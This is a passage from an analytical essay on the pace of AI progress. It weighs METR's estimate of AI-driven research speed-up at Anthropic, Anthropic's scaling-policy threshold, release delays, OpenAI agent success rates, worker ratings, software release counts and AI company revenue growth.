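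The first two steps are very sensitive to their inputs. The table assumes that methods accounted for half of the earlier progress and that AI caused the whole speed-up. It leaves out the third step.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in methods | If labour has a weight of 2/3 | If labour has a weight of 1/2 | If labour has a weight of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.6x | 2x | 2.6x | 4x |
| 1.4x (Ord's reading) | 1.8x | 2.4x | 3.2x | 6x |
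| 2x | 3x | 5x | 9x | 27x |
| 3x | 5x | 11x | 25x | 125x |

The labour speed-up in the 2x row also falls, from 9x to 4.6x, if AI gets only 80% of the credit. Without AI, the overall pace would then be 1.2 and methods would improve at 1.4 times the old rate, so AI would have to raise that rate from 1.4 to 3, a factor of 2.1. The effect would be similar if experiment compute rose to twice its old trend.

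Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a time warp in which every researcher gets ten days for each day outside, which is different from having ten times as many researchers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same idea. It defines a 4x speed-up as one the company could match without AI if its technical staff could work four hours in every hour, including time spent thinking and in meetings. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing even a 4x speed-up.

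The internal models in October were stronger than the ones Redwood Research had in mind, so both estimates could be right. But a jump from under 4x to 10x within months would be remarkable. Anyone who finds it implausible has reason to doubt one of Cotra's assumptions, METR's doubling, or the share of that doubling attributed to AI. Cotra notes that 10x is close to the staff's estimate of 12x, but the match adds little because those polls are such weak evidence.

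Cotra writes that if the speed-up is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That goes well beyond what METR measured. METR found no sign of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of them changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident in this finding. Anthropic also redacted the bottleneck analysis.

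### Anthropic's own threshold

A doubling in the rate of progress would have practical consequences for Anthropic under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. The version in force since July 2026 defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. If it meets the threshold, the company plans to have much stronger protection against model theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development.

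In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. If that figure is about as uncertain as the AECI result, it is indistinguishable from 2, so a threshold at exactly 2 leaves a lot to the company's judgement. The result also depends on the baseline. METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which may be higher.

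Anthropic's position changed quickly in November, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a filing early that month, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared METR's report with the policy and thought Anthropic already had. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had met the threshold, based partly on its current pace and partly on what it expects from its next models. It said only that it was evaluating the implications. The filing significantly supports METR's conclusion, since a company can be sued over false statements to investors, but it relies on the same internal data and partly on a forecast. On 5 November, McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

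### When public models stop showing the pace

Three internal Anthropic models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively. All three were better than anything Anthropic had released at the time. Anthropic therefore completed at least one stronger model during the summer gap in records on Epoch AI's public index, a gap that could have looked like a plateau.

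Release delays can create both a false plateau and a false acceleration. Suppose a developer's best internal model improves by 2 points every month, and the public normally gets each model two months later. After month 4, the developer becomes more cautious and holds models back until the delay reaches six months. By month 12, the delay is back to two months.

| Month | Best internal model | Best public model |
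|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 12 | 4 |
| 8 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 20 | 8 |
| 12 | 24 | 20 |

The public series stays flat for four months and later gains 12 points in two months, three times the true pace, even though nothing changed inside the company. If the longer delay had become permanent, the public series would have returned to its normal slope, but 8 points below its earlier trend line.

Unlike a release delay, a pause in training stops internal progress on new models. If releases are delayed by two months, the public wouldn't see the flat stretch until two months after it began, when the developer might already be training again. To tell a pause from a delay, an outsider needs to know when models finished training as well as when they came out.

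Such choices may become more common. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of A.I. models", and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. If developers do slow down, test scores could level off whether or not the technology has reached a limit. Restricted releases also make the technology's limits harder to judge. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public, but it gives Mythos 5.2, a variant of the same underlying model, only to vetted organisations. Companies can also run their own models with far more compute than customers can afford, so even a public model may perform better inside the company.

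Regular access for outside evaluators would make this gap easier to measure. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a separate arrangement under which six METR employees have had office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic since October. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. The six employees can't access customer data or the design of the models. The arrangement covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether OpenAI or Google has sped up in the same way.

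## Whether measured gains appear in real work

Anthropic redacted the most compelling evidence in METR's report, but OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents finish the jobs its researchers give them. Unlike benchmark tasks, these jobs come from ordinary work, and some requests may be vague or impossible. Outside AI companies, similar evidence comes from workers' ratings of AI output, counts of software releases, and revenue. Each of these measures lags behind capability, by a few weeks to more than a year.

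### How often OpenAI's agents finish a job

For OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post, the company used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at researchers' requests. It grouped the requests by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, a person had stepped in at least once. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, estimates how often agents succeed on their own:

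| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments used to train or test models.

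In September OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents working alone still failed about two-thirds of the tasks that take a person four to eight hours. Both can be true because the definition of a research intern allows human help and doesn't specify a success rate.

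These figures lag capability by only weeks because OpenAI's researchers can use models before release. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers in a poll preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. But two readings seven months apart give only an average rate of improvement, so they can't show whether success was rising faster by October than in the spring.

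### Sixteen minutes or two hours

Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, concludes from this kind of data that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in practice. By his calculation, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Converting ECI scores into METR's 80% time horizon gives estimates of roughly nine and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. He also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's trend predicts. Google DeepMind's chart, published with Gemini 4 Argon, covers only one period, so it can't show growth.

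The 16-minute figure already includes an adjustment in the agents' favour. Some requests are ambiguous or impossible, and the agent's tools sometimes break, so even a perfect agent would occasionally fail. If 10% of requests could not be completed, an agent with a 72% success rate would have completed 80% of the feasible ones. Naam could then read the horizon off the curve at 72%, where tasks are longer, instead of at 80%. At the slope that OpenAI's October figures imply, this would nearly double the horizon, which is far too little to close a gap of 33x.

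OpenAI's two task-length groups allow a rough check on Naam's claim of slow growth. Suppose the typical tasks in them take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and success follows METR's logistic curve. The horizons would then be:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

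The same four percentages therefore suggest fairly fast growth at the 50% success rate and very slow growth at the 80% rate. The curve became flatter between March and October because agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which moved the 50% point a long way and the 80% point only slightly. Naam's argument relies on the 80% point, which matters more to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

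However, the 80% row is an extrapolation from tasks of several hours to tasks of about 15 minutes, and it is extremely sensitive to small changes in success rates. If agents had completed 15% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have been under 6 minutes that month, and its doubling time would be four and a half months instead of 19. Naam's estimate should be more reliable because OpenAI's full chart also includes shorter tasks. But his estimate covers only four months of growth, and a change of a few percentage points in any group could alter it a lot.

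### Faster experts and different requests

Suppose OpenAI's and Google's estimates of human time assume a specialist who works ten times as fast as the people METR timed, the largest difference Naam mentions. A task that METR would record as 160 minutes would then count as 16 minutes in those estimates. Dividing the gaps by ten leaves about 3x and 4x. That is roughly two doublings, or about seven months of progress at the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's latest suite. If specialists are only three times as fast, the remaining gaps are 11x and 14x.

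The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. The rough October horizon of 133 minutes is about an eighteenth of the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's latest tasks, though OpenAI's researchers may also have been using other models. Much of the disagreement over levels could therefore come from which success rate is chosen and whose time is counted. Neither choice affects the pace of progress unless the gap keeps changing. Naam points out that exponential growth closes even a 100-fold gap in seven doublings.

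Researchers choose which jobs to delegate, which is a bigger problem for any claim about pace. Suppose that in March 90% of delegated tasks are easy and 10% are hard, and the agent completes 50% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. By October it completes 70% of the easy tasks and 22% of the hard ones, but researchers now delegate equal numbers of each. The overall success rate is 46% in both months, even though the agent has improved at both kinds of task. Grouping tasks by length only partly solves this, because two three-hour jobs can differ greatly in difficulty.

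The bias can also overstate progress if researchers learn what agents are good at and give them more of those tasks. OpenAI's rates are 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference code. If requests were split between these two tasks and monitoring grew from a tenth of them to half, the average would rise from 30% to 52% even if neither rate improved. According to iXBT, OpenAI warns that the choice of tasks may have changed as its models improved.

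The doubling of the success rate from 23% to 46% could understate or overstate how much the agents improved, because the mix of tasks also changed. In September OpenAI said that delegation of longer and higher-level tasks was becoming more common, which would hold the success rate down. It also reported especially large increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs, which would push the rate up, since these two kinds of work had the highest success rates in November. Without success rates for the same kinds of task in both months, it isn't clear which effect was larger.

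### More agent work than research progress

Researchers' use of agents has grown much faster than the agents' success rates. According to iXBT, daily agent running time per researcher rose from the equivalent of 0.5 eight-hour days to 5.7. Infobae dates the start of this elevenfold increase to May. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, 62% more than in September. Yet on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods and may use different benchmarks.

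OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than these activity measures, because the work that agents can't do will limit the pace. Much of that work seems to be deciding what to try. Infobae reports that pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one researcher credited it with key insights. Post-training and safety researchers still credited people with all the ideas they named.

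*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a July experiment that tested this weakness directly. A team centred at Princeton gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computing and six days to answer them. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents dropped promising directions after tests on poor data, and both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent. These reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two cases can't establish a trend. Still, success on well-defined tasks didn't carry over to a whole project.

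The ECI figure is also slow to reflect how agents affect research. Researchers began using agents heavily around the middle of 2026, and a model that benefited would have to be trained and tested before its score appeared. An average since August 2025 would therefore barely show a speed-up that started this summer.

### Workers' ratings and a misleading doubling time

Research at an AI company is a narrow sample of the economy, and Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) covered far more occupations in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They started from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks and used GPT-4 to select those where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. They collected about 12,000 realistic examples of these tasks and gave each one to five models from a set of 41. People with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more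 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

Mertens and colleagues report that the best models' success rate on tasks that take people about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across tasks that take people five minutes to 24 hours, failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. But the length of task that models could handle at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, slightly faster than METR's 89 days (about 2.9 months).

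Both figures describe the same improvement. The doubling time is so short because success hardly depends on task length in these data. Each tenfold increase in length lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27, or about 0.08 per doubling of length. For Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's older suite, each doubling of length lowered the log-odds by about 0.41.

A rise from 60% to 70% is a gain of 0.44 in log-odds. To find what that gain is worth in task length, we divide it by the slope of the curve:

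| | Workers' ratings | METR-like slope |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds per doubling of length | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Success on a 90-minute task | From 60% to 70% | From 60% to 70% |
| Doublings gained | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| Task length at 60% success | From 1.5 to 65 hours | From 1.5 to 3.2 hours |
| Doubling time over 15 months | 2.8 months | 14 months |

In both columns, the model's success rate on a 90-minute task rises by ten percentage points in 15 months. On the nearly flat curve, that gain is equivalent to a 43-fold increase in task length. The flatter the curve, the shorter the doubling time, and with a completely flat curve any improvement would give a doubling time of zero. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between task length and success in about half of the occupational groups, so a doubling time means very little there. The halving time of failures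 is a much better summary because it doesn't depend on how steep the curve is.

The curve may be flat because many long text-based jobs don't depend on a long chain of steps. One weak paragraph rarely ruins a report the way a single error can break a large program. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, so a worker would see AI gradually improve at most parts of the job instead of suddenly mastering one task length after another.

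A failure rate that halves every two to three years indicates steady progress, not a plateau, but the progress is much less dramatic than a 2.7-month doubling time suggests. If the trend continued, success rates would reach 88–97% by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because growth in compute and improvements in algorithms may slow. Their sample can't show acceleration, since it covers only five quarters and ends before the models of late 2025 and 2026. Its newest models were at least nine months old when the July version of the paper came out. The measured success rates are probably also too high, because the selection favoured work that suits language models and raters judged written answers without using them.

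### More code, few more releases

Software offers a more concrete measure because people can count finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports on a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. At the upper end, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release. Downloads showed no corresponding increase.

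AI-written code could be useful and still produce that result. Suppose coding takes up 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest goes to planning, review and testing. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole job takes 77% as long, so the team can release 1.3 times as often. Speeding up coding further would help less and less. Even if coding took no time, the team could release only about 1.56 times as often.

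Extra releases may also matter less than earlier ones. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that software now ships moderately faster, but that it is unclear whether its users are better off. A year earlier, many people had expected output to explode once AI could write nearly all the code. Many companies have since roughly reached that point without an explosion in output. Narayanan expects the same pattern in research as AI takes over more of its tasks, because people will still have to do the hard-to-specify work between tasks.

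These figures mostly show that activity is a poor proxy for output when judging the pace of AI progress. A 30% increase is a one-time gain from adopting tools, and the tools could improve much faster than that without producing many more releases. Downloads respond even more slowly, because users have to find a product and decide to switch to it.

### When total revenue accelerates and no company does

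Revenue covers every kind of work that customers will pay for. Todd added up the revenue of the frontier AI companies, leaving out Gemini because its revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's. The total grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8x in early 2026. Its doubling time fell from about seven months to four, so growth accelerated even in percentage terms.

Over the longer period, however, OpenAI had been growing at 3–4x a year and Anthropic at about 10x. A total of two such companies speeds up even if neither of them does. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5x every year, while the other starts with 1 and grows 10x:

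| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | |
| 1 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 4.1x |
| 2 | 123 | 100 | 223 | 4.9x |
| 3 | 429 | 1,000 | 1,429 | 6.4x |
| 4 | 1,501 | 10,000 | 11,501 | 8.0x |

The total's growth rate is an average of the two companies' growth rates, weighted by their revenue in the previous year. The faster company's weight rises from 9% to 70% over the four years, so the average moves towards 10x. The total cannot grow faster than 10x unless one of the companies speeds up.

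This effect probably explains only part of the real acceleration. If Anthropic's revenue grew 10x a year and the rest grew 3.5x, total growth of 4.7x in 2025 implies that Anthropic's share rose from about 18% to 39% during the year. The total should then grow about 6x in 2026. The difference between 6x and 8x came from companies growing faster than their usual rates, or from the noise in annualising a few months. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualised rate of 81x. Todd thought that was unlikely to last because there wasn't enough compute.

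Todd mainly asked whether Anthropic would keep growing about 10x a year once it could no longer take much market share from OpenAI, or slow towards OpenAI's rate. Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier, which shows no slowdown yet. But that year includes the burst in early 2026, so growth could already be slower than the yearly figure suggests.

How far revenue lags capability depends on how reliable customers need the product to be. On METR's tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a one-hour horizon at 50% success in February 2025, about a year before Anthropic's revenue surged. Todd puts the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released during the surge in February 2026, at one hour. Customers may have waited for that reliability, in which case revenue closely followed the 80% horizon. But one case is weak evidence, and new products such as Anthropic's coding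 agent Claude Code also made the models easier to buy and use.

The price of computing gives an earlier sign of demand, because companies have to rent chips before they can serve more customers. It had been falling about 30% a year, but Todd reported in spring 2026 that it had risen 30% in four months. He suggested that coding agents might be responsible, since they could do an hour-long task for $0.30 that would cost $30 in human labour. A chip shortage can push prices up even if models stop improving, and higher prices raise the revenue companies earn from the same amount of work.
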